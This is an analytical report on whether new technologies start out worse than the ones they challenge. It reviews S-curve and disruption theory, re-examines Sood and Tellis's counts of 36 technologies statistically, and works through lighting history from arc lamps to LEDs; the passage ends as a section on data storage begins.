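# Do New Technologies Usually Start Out Worse Than the Ones They Challenge?

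## What does it mean to start out worse, and why was it expected?

In the nineteenth century, American companies cut ice from frozen lakes in winter, packed it in sawdust and sold it through the summer. When factories began to make ice by machine, it had the defect of being cloudy. In EDUCAUSE's *The Dynamics of Innovation*, James Utterback, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this example to illustrate what he considers a regular pattern. A new technology is crude when it first appears, so people expect it to have only limited use. Then it improves and eventually replaces what came before it.

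Ice fits the pattern well, but it is less obvious that most technologies do. For decades, the evidence was mainly case histories like this one. The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis later collected performance records across whole markets, and reported in 2005 and 2011 that about half of new technologies already outperformed the old ones when they first went on sale.

The question also matters for artificial intelligence. Some people expect narrow AI services, cheap systems that each do a single bounded task, to start out as inferior substitutes for general AI agents and catch up later. History supports this expectation only if earlier technologies followed the same pattern.

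### Terms and a worked example

In this report, a technology is a way of meeting a need using a distinct scientific principle. Incandescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes are different technologies because a bulb heats a filament until it glows, while a diode passes current through a semiconductor. An incandescent bulb with a better filament is still the same technology.

Technologies compete on many attributes. The primary dimension is the measure of performance that most buyers in a market care about most, such as the capacity of a storage device. A secondary dimension is any other attribute, such as size, power use or noise. The dominant technology is the one that performs best on the primary dimension when a new one enters the market. Incumbent firms already sell in the market, and entrant firms are new to it. These terms are separate from those for technologies because an incumbent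 can also introduce the new technology.

Suppose households buy devices that purify drinking water, and care most about how many litres a device purifies per hour. The old technology strains water through porous clay. The new one kills germs with ultraviolet light. The products and numbers in this example are imaginary.

| Year | Clay filter (litres per hour) | Ultraviolet purifier (litres per hour) |
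|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 6 |
| 2 | 69 | 17 |
| 4 | 73 | 43 |
| 6 | 76 | 77 |
| 8 | 78 | 103 |
| 10 | 79 | 114 |

The purifier first goes on sale with about a tenth of the filter's output, so it enters below the dominant technology. If its makers had launched it at 90 litres an hour, it would have entered above. Sood and Tellis call entry below a "lower attack" and entry above an "upper attack." The table also contains one crossing, a point when one technology's performance overtakes another's. It falls just before year 6.

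Nothing else about the purifier affects the label. Even if it weighed a fifth as much as the filter, and some hikers bought it in year 0 for that reason, it still entered below, because most buyers wanted litres. In a market of hikers, with weight as the primary dimension, the same device would have entered above.

### The S-curve and the single crossing

Both columns follow what innovation scholars call an S-curve. Performance creeps up at first, then rises fast, then flattens out near a ceiling. One common formula for such a curve is the logistic function,

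$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

where $P(t)$ is performance at time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets how steep the climb is, and $m$ is the moment of fastest improvement, when performance stands at half the ceiling. The clay filter has a ceiling of 80 litres an hour and improved fastest four years before the purifier arrived ($L = 80$, $k = 0.3$, $m = -4$). The purifier has a ceiling of 120 and improves fastest in year 5 ($L = 120$, $k = 0.6$, $m = 5$).

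Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made the S-curve a staple of business strategy with his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) set out his reasoning step by step in *Choosing Technology*. Early on, engineers do not know which designs will work. Most of their effort goes into experiments, many of which fail, and they gain more knowledge than performance. Once they know which design to pursue, the same spending produces much larger improvements. Later the gains shrink again as the design nears its physical or architectural limits. The S-curve plots performance against effort, but researchers who cannot observe what every firm in an industry spent on development often use time instead.

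The familiar picture of one technology succeeding another puts two of these curves on the same chart. It assumes that each technology follows an S-curve and that the new one starts lower than the old one and ends higher. The curves must therefore cross, and if they are logistic, they cross exactly once. Setting the two formulas equal and clearing the fractions leaves a constant plus two exponential terms, an expression that can equal zero at most twice. Because the new technology starts behind and finishes ahead, the lead must change an odd number of times, so it changes once. This result depends on the S-curve assumption, and the lead may change again if the old technology can leave its plateau for a second burst of improvement.

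The idea that a new technology starts out worse than its rival is a separate assumption that does not follow from the S-curve. The curve's slow beginning means only that the technology improves more slowly at first than it does later. Much of that slow period can pass in a laboratory, before the technology goes on sale. If the makers of the ultraviolet purifier had kept it off the market until year 8, it would have followed the same S-curve but entered above its rival, at 103 litres an hour against 78.

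Gans and colleagues also point out that theorists treat the S-curve as a fact about a technology, yet explain its shape by firms' choice to explore first and exploit what they have learned later. Their example is two electric car companies, Better Place and Tesla, which both relied on lithium-ion batteries when these were expensive and stored little energy. Better Place took the battery as it was and built stations across Israel where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla put its first batteries into a luxury car whose buyers did not much mind the price, kept developing the batteries, and had a mainstream sedan by 2018. The cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2018.

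Gans and colleagues conclude that an S-curve is better understood as a range of possible outcomes, and that the firm's strategy determines which one it gets. If they are right, a technology's performance at entry depends partly on when the firm chooses to start selling it, and to whom.

### Who expected a low start, and their reasons

The expectation is older than Foster's book. In 1976 Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel, who were studying how established firms respond to technological threats, described the typical new technology as "initially crude and expensive", in a passage which Utterback (1993) quotes in *Radical Innovation*. They also wrote that a new technology's sales usually pass the old one's within five to fourteen years of its introduction, though its performance may pass the old one's at a different time.

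Utterback, whose 1994 book *Mastering the Dynamics of Innovation* is one of the standard works in the field, put the point more carefully. In the EDUCAUSE article he writes that when a new technology first appears, the established one "generally offers better performance or cost". The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and "or cost" means the sentence also covers a new technology that performs better but costs more, which counts as "entry above" under the earlier definitions.

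Foster argued that technologies improve slowly at first, which implies a low start if a technology at the bottom of its curve is compared with a mature rival. He wrote that he knew of no comprehensive statistics on changes in market leadership that would stand up to academic scrutiny, but his feeling was that leadership passes to other firms in about seven out of ten technological transitions.

Anderson and Tushman used more systematic data in their 1990 study, which covered cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, all up to the early 1980s. They found that a breakthrough begins an "era of ferment", in which competing designs multiply until one becomes the industry's standard, or dominant design. In these industries the original version of a breakthrough never became the standard, and most of the technical progress they observed came during the ferment. This is good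 evidence that first versions leave a great deal of room for improvement, but it doesn't show that they are worse than the old technology, because a first version can already be better than the old technology and still have much room to improve.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School published two articles in 1992 on S-curves in the disk drive industry, and Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal wrote more generally in 2002 about how emerging technologies find their markets. In both accounts, a technology that cannot yet satisfy the main market can develop in a niche, among buyers who want something different from it, and can enter the main market after it has improved.

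The reasons these writers give are mostly sensible. The most direct is that the new design is unrefined, and the cloudy ice is a fair example. Another is that a new technology has to compete with an old one that has been improved for years, not with its original version. Utterback cites Ralph Gomory and Roland Schmitt, who noted that memory chips went from one bit to a million in about twenty years, and that incandescent bulbs had become fifteen times as efficient as Edison's.

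The old technology also keeps improving after a challenger appears. Utterback observes that firms commit most heavily to the old technology when it is threatened, and that it peaks only after the threat has become mortal. That would make a newcomer look worse early on. It also conflicts with the idea that the old technology had already reached its ceiling when the newcomer arrived, because a technology at its ceiling could not have improved sharply.

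A new technology may also lack complements, the other products and services it needs to be useful. *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview about research by Adner and Rahul Kapoor, gives the example of electric cars, where the technology may be ready but the charging network still needs investment. Strictly speaking, missing complements are a reason for slow adoption. They explain poor performance only if performance means what users get in practice, such as how far a driver can travel in a day on existing chargers, rather than what the car can do on a test track.

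For these reasons, new technologies probably often start out worse than the ones they challenge. But a new technology could use a scientific principle so much better suited to the job that even a rough first version beats a polished old product.

### What disruption theory claims

Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, whose original example was the disk drive, describes one class of innovation. It is narrower than the S-curve writers' generalisation about new technologies, although it is often treated as part of the same expectation.

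In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) restate the division between sustaining and disruptive innovations. Most innovations are "sustaining", meaning they improve a product along the dimensions mainstream customers already value. The rarer disruptive kind is worse on those dimensions at first but has a different mix of attributes, often a smaller size, a lower price or greater convenience, that appeals to customers at the fringes of the market. So a sustaining innovation can perform much better than the dominant technology when it enters the market without contradicting the theory.

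The rest of the theory explains how an inferior product could unseat a leading firm. Incumbent firms tend to improve their products faster than their customers' needs grow, until the products offer more than most buyers can use. This creates an opening for a simpler product at the bottom of the market. The incumbent has little reason to compete there, since the margins are low, the market is small and its best customers don't want the simpler product. The entrant has a strong incentive to improve its product so that it can sell to more profitable buyers. As the entrant moves up, the incumbent retreats towards its most demanding customers, where margins are still good.

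Christensen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disruption. In a low-end disruption, the entrant takes the least demanding customers of an existing market, as steel minimills and discount retailers did. In a new-market disruption, it sells to people who would otherwise have bought nothing. Sony did this in the 1950s by selling transistor radios to teenagers, while incumbents such as RCA were putting transistors into products for the markets they already served with vacuum tubes. Because both used the same technology, Christensen and colleagues conclude that no innovation is inherently disruptive, and that much depends on which customers a firm chooses to serve with it. This makes it hard to classify technologies by how they entered the market, because the answer can vary with the firm.

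Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, explains that in Christensen's framework disruption occurs when the new technology reaches the performance that mainstream buyers demand, even if the old technology still performs better. In the water example, suppose most households need 40 litres an hour. The ultraviolet purifier passes that mark just before year 4, when the clay filter is producing about 73. Households that prefer the lighter device can switch then, about two years before it catches up with the filter, and they could switch even if it never caught up.

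Danneels was unsure that a disruptive technology has to start out worse. DVDs always had a better picture than videocassettes, and Amazon.com began in the mainstream market rather than at its low end. He thought the essential feature was a change in the measures on which firms compete, and that low initial performance was perhaps only typical. But he also suspected that disruption requires a period of growth in a marginal market that incumbents ignore. He left the question open and complained that Christensen had given no clear criteria for deciding which technologies are disruptive.

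Utterback and Acee (2002), in *Nano-technology*, argued more bluntly that by stressing only "attack from below", Christensen had overlooked other patterns of change that might matter as much or more. They sorted cases by whether the new product was higher or lower than the old one on cost, traditional performance and added performance, and gave an example of each of the eight combinations. Early electronic calculators cost much more than slide rules, weighed more and needed electricity, but they were far better at calculating, and the slide rule makers soon went out of business. Fuel injection cost more than the carburettor and performed better, and it spread from luxury and sports cars to ordinary ones. The digital camera cost more than the film camera and was worse on traditional performance, but people could edit, store and send its pictures.

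The new product is ahead on traditional performance in four of the eight combinations, but that follows from how the grid is built and doesn't show how often new technologies enter above. Still, the calculator and the fuel injector are plain cases of entry above followed by a move down into the mass market, the reverse of Christensen's route. It is a little odd that Utterback, who already had this list, still made the general statement about crude newcomers in the later EDUCAUSE article. Perhaps he thought the exceptions were few.

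If a large share of new technologies started out better than the ones they challenged, that would count directly against the generalisation in the S-curve literature. It would do little to disruption theory, because Christensen could class most of those technologies as sustaining innovations, which he had always said were the majority. The testable part of his theory is about companies. Konno (2026), in *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory*, describes the theory as an explanation of why high-performing established firms lose market share to emerging ones.

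A test of the theory therefore differs from a survey of performance at entry. Christensen and colleagues report a test by Michael Raynor, in which researchers read the business plans of 48 ventures that Intel had backed and predicted which had survived, without knowing the outcomes. They predicted that a sustaining venture would succeed where Intel was already an incumbent, and that a disruptive one would succeed if Intel had given it an autonomous unit. Only about one venture in ten had survived, and the predictions were right more often than chance would explain. But the researchers were predicting survival, and a venture can survive whether its product was better or worse than existing ones at entry.

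## How often have new technologies entered ahead of the old?

To find out how often new technologies start out worse, a researcher has to list all the technologies in a market, including the ones that sold badly, and look up how each performed when it first went on sale. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis did this for 14 technologies in a 2005 article and for 36 in a paper that first circulated in 2010. In both samples, more than half of the new technologies were ahead of the old ones when they entered the market, though the margin in the larger sample was only two technologies.

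### The first count: 14 technologies

In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, Sood and Tellis (2004) examined performance data for 23 technologies. For their 2005 article, they dropped lighting and painkillers, which left 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, display monitors, printers and data transfer. The primary dimension was storage capacity for memory, resolution for monitors and printers, and speed for data transfer. They compared each technology with the one that arrived just before it in the same market. The first technology in each market had no predecessor, so there were ten pairs.

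No single source held all the performance records, so Sood and Tellis assembled them by what they call the historical method, reconstructing a market's past from documents. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) lists the kinds of document used for the larger study: technical journals, trade publications, press releases, company timelines, white papers from research organisations, annual reports of industry associations, and museum records. From these they worked out which technologies were on sale, who supplied them, and how well the best product of each performed over the years.

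The 2005 article reports that a majority of the new technologies performed better than the old ones from the time of their introduction. It also notes that each later monitor technology entered with inferior resolution, which is consistent with the majority finding if monitors were the exception. Liquid crystal displays, plasma screens and organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs) followed the cathode-ray tube into that market. If all three count as starting behind, the new technology started ahead in at most seven of the ten pairs. A majority of ten is at least six, so the number would be six or seven, and at most one of the seven newcomers in the other three markets would have started behind.

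The remark about monitors might mean only that plasma and OLED screens had worse resolution than the cathode-ray tube, which was the best display available. One or both could still have had better resolution than the technology that came just before it. In that case, as many as nine technologies could have entered ahead of the old.

Ten pairs are too few to estimate a general rate. If seven of ten new technologies entered ahead of the old ones, a 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 40 to 89 percent. (The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples.) The article showed that new technologies commonly entered ahead in these four markets, but that in a single market all of them could enter behind.

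### The second count: 36 technologies

For the larger study, Sood and Tellis put lighting and painkillers back, added music recording, and lengthened the lists for memory, monitors and printers.

| Market | Technologies | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | 9 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Display monitors | 6 | Pixels per square inch |
| Computer printers | 5 | Dots per square inch |
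| Electrical lighting | 5 | Lumens per watt |
| Music recording | 5 | Megabytes per square inch |
| Painkillers | 3 | Number needed to treat |
| Data transfer | 3 | Bits per second |

Lumens per watt measures how much light a lamp gives for the electricity it uses. The number needed to treat is the number of patients who must take a drug for one more to get relief than would have without it. It is the only measure in the table for which lower is better.

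Sood and Tellis chose the markets deliberately. They wanted at least two technologies in each, a mixture of old and young markets, and some overlap with earlier research so that others could compare results. Within each market, though, they included every technology ever sold, even several that never got beyond a niche. The memory list runs from punched cards to holographic storage and includes half-forgotten devices such as the acoustic delay line, which held data as pulses of sound travelling through a medium. Including every technology is the study's main advantage over case histories. A writer who starts from famous upheavals will mostly find technologies that won, especially those that started badly, because they make the best stories.

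Sood and Tellis's records cover 53 years for printers and 127 for lighting, and add up to 1,942 technology-years, each being one technology observed for one year. That is a lot of data on how performance changes over time, but each technology enters only once, so the sample has only 36 observations of how technologies start.

### What counts as entry

Several of Sood and Tellis's rules affect whether a technology is labeled "above" or "below", starting with how they date its entry. They use the first commercial product and ignore earlier technical papers, announcements and prototypes. By then, scientists have often worked on the underlying principle for years, sometimes decades, and the technology enters with the benefit of that work. This is the right rule for studying what buyers face when a technology arrives. Measuring how well each new principle worked when scientists first demonstrated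 it would probably produce less favorable results for the same 36 histories.

Sood and Tellis also measure each technology by its best product on the market, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Floppy disks and hard disks both store data magnetically, for instance, but hard disks hold more, so magnetic storage is measured by their capacity. A technology in its first year may have only one product, while an established one has a whole range, of which only the best counts. A newcomer could therefore be better than what most people owned and still enter below the older technology.

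The comparison also changed between the two studies. The 2005 study compared each technology with its predecessor. The larger study compares it with the dominant technology, the best performer at the time, regardless of when that technology arrived. The water purifiers from the previous section illustrate the difference. In year 4, the clay filter produces 73 litres an hour and the newer ultraviolet device produces 43. A third kind of purifier that entered the market that year at 60 litres would outperform its predecessor, the ultraviolet device, but not the dominant technology, the clay filter. The second test is harder to pass, and it gets harder as more technologies enter a market, since the ninth memory technology has to beat the best of the other eight.

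Finally, the labels have only two values, so the tally doesn't measure how far ahead a newcomer was. One that beats the old technology by 1 percent counts the same as one that beats it a hundredfold.

### Seventeen below, nineteen above

Sood and Tellis report that 47 percent of all 36 technologies entered below the dominant one. They don't give counts, but 17 out of 36 is 47.2 percent, so 17 entered below and 19 above.

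Other figures in the working paper allow a check. Of the technologies that entered below, 12 percent were cheaper than the dominant technology, and 2 out of 17 is 11.8 percent. Sood and Tellis tested this against an even split with a chi-square statistic, which grows as the observed counts move away from the expected ones. An even split of 17 would be 8.5 and 8.5. With 2 cheaper and 15 dearer, the statistic is

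$$\chi^2 = \frac{(2-8.5)^2}{8.5} + \frac{(15-8.5)^2}{8.5} \approx 9.9$$

and 9.9 is the value they report. These are the counts that the percentages imply:

| | Entered below | Entered above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced by an entrant firm | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Introduced by an incumbent firm | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Cheaper than the dominant technology | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| More expensive | 15 | 17 | 32 |
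| All technologies | 17 | 19 | 36 |

The working paper reports a chi-square of 0.7 for the source of technologies that entered above the old ones, but the counts of 11 and 8 give about 0.5. The difference does not matter in practice because neither value is close to statistical significance.

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis 2011), the *Marketing Science* version, covers the same number of technologies and markets as the earlier version. It reaches the same conclusions about who introduces technologies that enter below the old ones and what those technologies cost.

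The split by market is clearest for lighting, where two of the five technologies listed were ahead of the dominant technology when they arrived and three were behind. The two ahead were arc-discharge and gas-discharge lamps, which pass a current through gas at high and low pressure respectively. The other three were light-emitting diodes, a lamp that excites gas with microwaves, and the incandescent bulb. The incandescent bulb's placement is odd because it is the first technology on the list.

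The same must be true of the first technology listed in each of the other six markets, since the labels cover all 36 technologies. Leaving out all seven first technologies leaves 29. If all seven were labelled as entering below, then 10 of the remaining 29 entered below, or 34 percent. If only the incandescent bulb was, the figure is 16 of 29, or 55 percent. The share stays near a half, but whether it is above or below depends on how Sood and Tellis labelled a few technologies that had no rival on the list.

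The larger study is also not an independent confirmation of the smaller one, because it includes all four markets from 2005. If the ten original pairs kept their labels and six or seven of them were entries above, then the other 26 technologies contributed 12 or 13 entries above and 13 or 14 below. On that assumption, the new cases split almost evenly, and the slight lead of "above" in the total comes from the markets Sood and Tellis had already studied.

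### How far 36 cases can go

Suppose for the moment that the 36 technologies are independent draws from some wider population of new technologies. A standard way to put an interval around a proportion is Wilson's formula,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed proportion, $n$ the number of cases, and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. With $\hat p = 17/36$ and $n = 36$, the interval for the share of technologies that enter below runs from 32 to 63 percent.

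But the cases are not independent. Technologies in the same market face the same rivals and compete on the same measure, and the 2005 finding about monitors suggests that they can share the same fate. If three monitor technologies all enter below because cathode-ray tubes happened to have very good resolution, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size,

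$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the typical size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two members of the same group. Here $m$ is about 5.8, because the average has to give more weight to large markets such as memory. Nobody has estimated $\rho$ for these data. If it were 0.2, a moderate value, 36 technologies would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 27 and 69 percent. Even this is probably generous, since with only seven markets a single unusual one can move the total a good deal.

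A single counterexample would refute the claim that new technologies always start out worse, and there are 19. The intervals rule out the weaker claim that four out of five start out worse, since 80 percent lies well outside both. If that were the true rate and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing 17 or fewer of the 36 start out worse would be about one in 80,000.

Weaker versions of the old expectation fit the data better. If two thirds of all new technologies started out worse than the old ones, a result like this one would turn up in about one of every 80 samples of 36 independent cases. But 67 percent falls inside the wider interval, so whether the data rule it out depends on how strongly outcomes within a market are correlated. The data give no reason to reject a true figure of 55 or 60 percent, which may be all Utterback meant by "generally."

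The sample does not show that new technologies usually start out better, either. Nineteen of the 36 entered above the old technology, but a fair coin tossed 36 times comes up heads at least 19 times in 43 percent of trials. The sample supports at most the conclusion that entry above and entry below are both common. The proportions could easily be two to one in favour of "above" or somewhat more than three to two in favour of "below".

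This is still a big change for someone trying to guess how the next technology will start. The writers in the previous section gave reasons to expect a poor start, and those reasons may well apply in all 36 cases, but in about half of them the new principle was good enough to enter ahead anyway. Newness is therefore a weak reason to expect a technology to be worse, and a forecaster would do better to look at the particular principle and the particular measure.

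### Who introduced them

If disruption theory is right about firms' incentives, incumbents should introduce the technologies that start out better than the old ones, and entrants should introduce those that start out worse. Sood and Tellis quote Christensen's 1997 claim that the leaders in disruptive technologies were entrants "in every instance".

Their own counts do not show this pattern. Entrants introduced 8 of the 17 technologies that started out worse than the old one (47 percent) and 11 of the 19 that started out better (58 percent). This gap is small and opposite to the theory's prediction. An interval for the difference runs from 43 percentage points against the theory to 22 points in its favour. So knowing whether a newcomer or an established company launched a technology helps little in guessing whether it was better or worse than the old one.

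How much this weakens Christensen's claim depends partly on how "incumbent" is defined. Sood and Tellis count any firm that already competed in the same market, even one with a minor share. They class Philips as an incumbent when it introduced microwave lamps, because it already sold incandescent ones, and Optware, founded to develop holographic storage, as an entrant. Christensen contrasted entrants with an industry's "incumbent leaders", which would not include a company with 3 percent of the market. Some of the nine incumbents that introduced inferior technologies may have been small firms like that, with less to lose from a change and more reason to take risks.

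When several firms developed a technology together, Sood and Tellis credit the one that first sold a product. Much of the work may therefore belong to firms that do not appear in the count. Universal Display Corporation, for example, led the early research on OLED screens with partners that included Sony, Samsung, DuPont and the US Army. The first seller also need not be the firm that matters later. Optel introduced liquid crystal displays, but Samsung overtook the established firms with them. Christensen wrote about companies that both developed and adopted disruptive technologies, so a count of first sellers tests only part of his argument.

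Even with these allowances, the counts are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. If entrants introduced 90 percent of the technologies that enter below, a sample of 17 would be extremely unlikely to include only 8 introduced by entrants. The true share could still be 60 or 65 percent, because the interval estimated from 17 cases runs from 26 to 69 percent.

### What they cost

Sood and Tellis found that only two of the 17 technologies that entered below the dominant technology (12 percent) were cheaper than it at entry, or two of the 36 in the whole sample. This is the most lopsided finding in the study, and a surprising one, since Christensen expected worse products to cost less and it is hard to see who would buy them otherwise.

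Two of the 36 new technologies were both worse and cheaper than the ones they challenged, the combination many people picture when they hear the word "disruption". Another 17 were better and more expensive, 15 were worse and more expensive, and two were better and cheaper. Since 32 of the 36 cost more than the technology they challenged, a high price at entry is much more common among new technologies than poor performance.

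The sample is small, but the split is lopsided enough that this hardly matters. For 2 out of 17, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 34 percent. It is therefore unlikely that even half of the technologies that entered below the old ones in comparable markets were cheap, though a third is just about possible. Sood and Tellis put the probability of a split this uneven, if the true split were even, at less than one in a thousand. Their chi-square of 9.9 corresponds to between one and two in a thousand, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

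The pattern is clearest in printers, where all five technologies, including laser and inkjet, cost more at entry than the dominant technology. Sood and Tellis compared product prices and lacked data on price per unit of performance in most markets. A product with a higher price can still cost less per unit of performance, and this could be true of any of the 17 technologies that were better and more expensive than the dominant one. The 15 that were worse and more expensive also cost more per unit of performance.

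Sood and Tellis argue that people bought those 15 because a new technology almost always introduces a new secondary dimension of competition. Liquid crystal displays introduced compactness, plasma screens introduced size, and OLED screens introduced convenience and low power consumption. The resolution of a cathode-ray tube didn't matter to someone who needed a screen thin enough for a portable computer.

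The 15 cases of worse and more expensive technologies finding buyers seem to support what Christensen said about niches. There is almost no support for the other half of his theory, in which a cheap, simple product serves customers to whom the old technology offers more than they need. But his examples of this low-end disruption include discount retailers, which changed how a business worked without relying on a new scientific principle, and a study that defines technologies by their scientific principles would miss such cases. The finding shows that new principles rarely entered these seven markets as the cheap option, but it is little evidence of how often cheap, inferior products appear in markets generally.

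Low prices may still have helped the few technologies that had them. In the working paper's model, technologies with a low price at entry were more likely to overtake the old ones. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis 2014), a short later article with the same main title, repeats this but adds that price mattered less than quality, and that technologies introduced at high prices also succeeded when they were superior. The point about quality is safer, because the estimated effect of a low entry price rests on only four technologies.

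## What happened in lighting, data storage and displays?

Sood and Tellis's two labels leave out how far ahead of or behind the old technology each new one started. Engineering records and product specifications show how large some of these gaps were. They also cast doubt on some of the dates and labels in the datasets.

### Lighting

Engineers call a lamp's lumens per watt its efficacy. Many of the figures below come from *The electric lamp*, a 1979 review of a century of lighting by Anderson and Saby, two researchers at General Electric.

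| Lamp | Date | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's carbon filament | 1879 | 1.4 |
| Arc lamp burning in open air | from about 1880 | up to 25 |
| Cooper Hewitt mercury lamp (low pressure) | 1901 | about 15 |
| First practical tungsten filament | 1904 | 7.8 |
| First Philips sodium lamp (low pressure) | 1932 | 49 |
| Mercury lamp (high pressure) | after 1945 | just over 50 |
| Sodium lamp (high pressure) | 1964–65 | about 100 |
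| Sodium lamp (low pressure) | 1979 | 183 |
| First white LED | 1996 | 5 |

When Thomas Edison tested his first successful bulb in October 1879, its main electric rival was the arc lamp, in which a current jumps a gap between two carbon rods. Arc lamps were just coming into use for street lighting. Scientists who measured a replica of Edison's bulb in 1929 got 1.4 lumens per watt. Open-air arc lamps could reach up to 25 lumens per watt, about 18 times as much, but the difference in 1879 was probably smaller because the earliest ones may not have come near that maximum.

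People bought the bulb anyway because an arc lamp was hardly usable at home. Even the smallest gave about 6,000 lumens, far too much for a room. Arc lamps were also noisy, flickered and gave off noxious gases. Edison's bulb was smaller and cleaner, and Sood and Tellis list both size and cleanliness among the secondary dimensions for lighting.

The incandescent bulb is the first technology on their list, yet they label it as entering below. The arc lamp may also explain this, because the bulb did enter below the open-air arc. But their list has no arc lighting before 1908.

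#### Discharge lamps

A modern 100-watt bulb that makes light by heating a filament converts only 7 percent of its electricity into visible light and about 80 percent into invisible radiation. In a discharge lamp, the atoms of a gas or vapour give off light at particular wavelengths instead. Sood and Tellis class high-pressure discharge lamps as arc discharge and low-pressure ones as gas discharge.

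Sood and Tellis date arc discharge to 1908, credit it to Peter Cooper Hewitt's company and classify it as entering above the existing technology. At about 15 lumens per watt, Cooper Hewitt's mercury lamp was about twice as efficient as the first tungsten bulbs. But Anderson and Saby describe it as a low-pressure lamp, already known by 1901. Under Sood and Tellis's definitions, that makes it gas discharge rather than arc discharge, unless they meant a later product from the same company. If open-air arcs count as rivals, the lamp also entered below them, with about 60 percent of their best efficacy.

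Buyers also cared about more than efficacy. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the lamp's light as blue-green, and Anderson and Saby quote a complaint from a 1912 book on electric lamps that people under it "present the appearance of the dead."

The two datasets give different dates for gas discharge. Sood and Tellis's 2010 paper dates its introduction by Philips to 1908 and microwave lamps to 1932. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) dates gas discharge to 1932 and microwave lamps to 1989. The 2012 version looks right, because Edison Tech Center's *The Sodium Lamp* confirms that Philips began selling low-pressure sodium lamps in 1932. According to Lamptech's *Early Sodium Lamp Designs*, the first model drew 82 watts and gave 4,000 lumens, which works out to about 49 lumens per watt.

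That is more than three times the Cooper Hewitt lamp and about twice the best open-air arcs, which were mostly out of use by then. Low-pressure sodium therefore entered the market well above the dominant technology, whichever of the two that was.

#### Did arc discharge ever take the lead back?

Sood and Tellis report that gas discharge then stagnated and fell behind arc discharge, which kept improving. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again.

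Going by the independent figures, the first change could have happened at either of two points. One was after the Second World War, when high-pressure mercury lamps became practical for wide use, at a little over 50 lumens per watt. If low-pressure sodium lamps were still at their 1932 level, the mercury lamps would have been ahead by a few percent. The other was in 1964 or 1965, when the high-pressure sodium lamp reached the market. It gave around 100 lumens per watt at its introduction, according to *Sodium-vapor lamp*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, and would have taken the lead if the best low-pressure lamp of the time gave less.

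Lamptech's *The Low Pressure Sodium Lamp* contradicts both possibilities. It states that this lamp has consistently been the most efficient light source available since 1932, which would mean that arc discharge never regained the lead. The disagreement is about how good low-pressure sodium lamps were between about 1945 and 1965. If Sood and Tellis's records missed a model or two, they would show no improvement during a period when the lamp was improving. Their account of arc lamps improving "every few years" also fits badly with the 2012 paper, whose model puts about ten years between improvements.

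Low-pressure sodium's later lead is undisputed. By 1979 it gave 183 lumens per watt, against 120 for high-pressure sodium and 100 for metal halide, another high-pressure type. Part of this lead came from the eye's high sensitivity to yellow light. The low-pressure lamp turned 36 percent of its electricity into visible light, hardly more than metal halide's 34 percent, but nearly all of that light was yellow, and lumens count light according to the eye's sensitivity. Everything under the lamp looked yellow or grey, so people used it mostly to light roads.

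#### The LED

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) started much further behind. The 2010 paper dates their start to 1971 and the 2012 paper to 1965, but both dates refer to small coloured lights for instruments. In 1979 Anderson and Saby still judged LEDs too expensive and too inefficient for general lighting.

LEDs' later progress gives a rough estimate of their early efficiency. *By the numbers*, a post on a forum for torch enthusiasts, puts commercial white LEDs at 150 lumens per watt about 130 years after Edison's bulb, or around 2009. Sood and colleagues fitted a growth rate for LEDs of 0.13 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 14 percent. Counting back from 150 at that rate gives about half a lumen per watt in 1965, one two-hundredth of the efficiency of the new high-pressure sodium lamp. Engineers usually put the first red diodes closer to a tenth of a lumen per watt, which would make the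 sodium lamp about a thousand times as efficient.

Whether those early diodes belonged to the lighting market is debatable, since nobody could have lit a room with them. The first white LEDs are a better starting point for lighting. At 5 lumens per watt in 1996, they had about one thirty-seventh of the efficacy that low-pressure sodium had reached by 1979, and a bit less than a third of an ordinary 100-watt bulb's. The LED therefore entered with lower efficacy than existing lamps on either date, but moving the date by thirty years changes the gap by a factor of at least five.

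Early LEDs were small, which kept them selling as indicator lights and in watches and calculators while their efficacy improved. The National Academies later put LEDs with good colour at 60 to 188 lumens per watt, against 14.2 for a traditional 60-watt bulb. By January 2023 the best coloured LEDs on the market reached about 235, according to *The most efficient and brightest LEDs!*, a hobbyist's running survey. Household bulbs now on sale reach 210, the threshold for the European Union's top energy class. LEDs have therefore passed every earlier type of lamp, including low-pressure sodium lamps, which reach at most about 190. The National Academies calculate that a perfect source of white light with good colour would give 408, so LEDs can still improve.

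### Data storage

This section compares storage technologies by density, in bits per square inch. Sood and colleagues date magnetic storage to 1937, optical storage to 1982 and magneto-optical storage to 1986. A hard disk records data by magnetising tiny regions of a spinning platter. On an optical disc such as a CD, a laser reads a spiral of microscopic pits. A magneto-optical disc records magnetically and uses a laser to read the data back.

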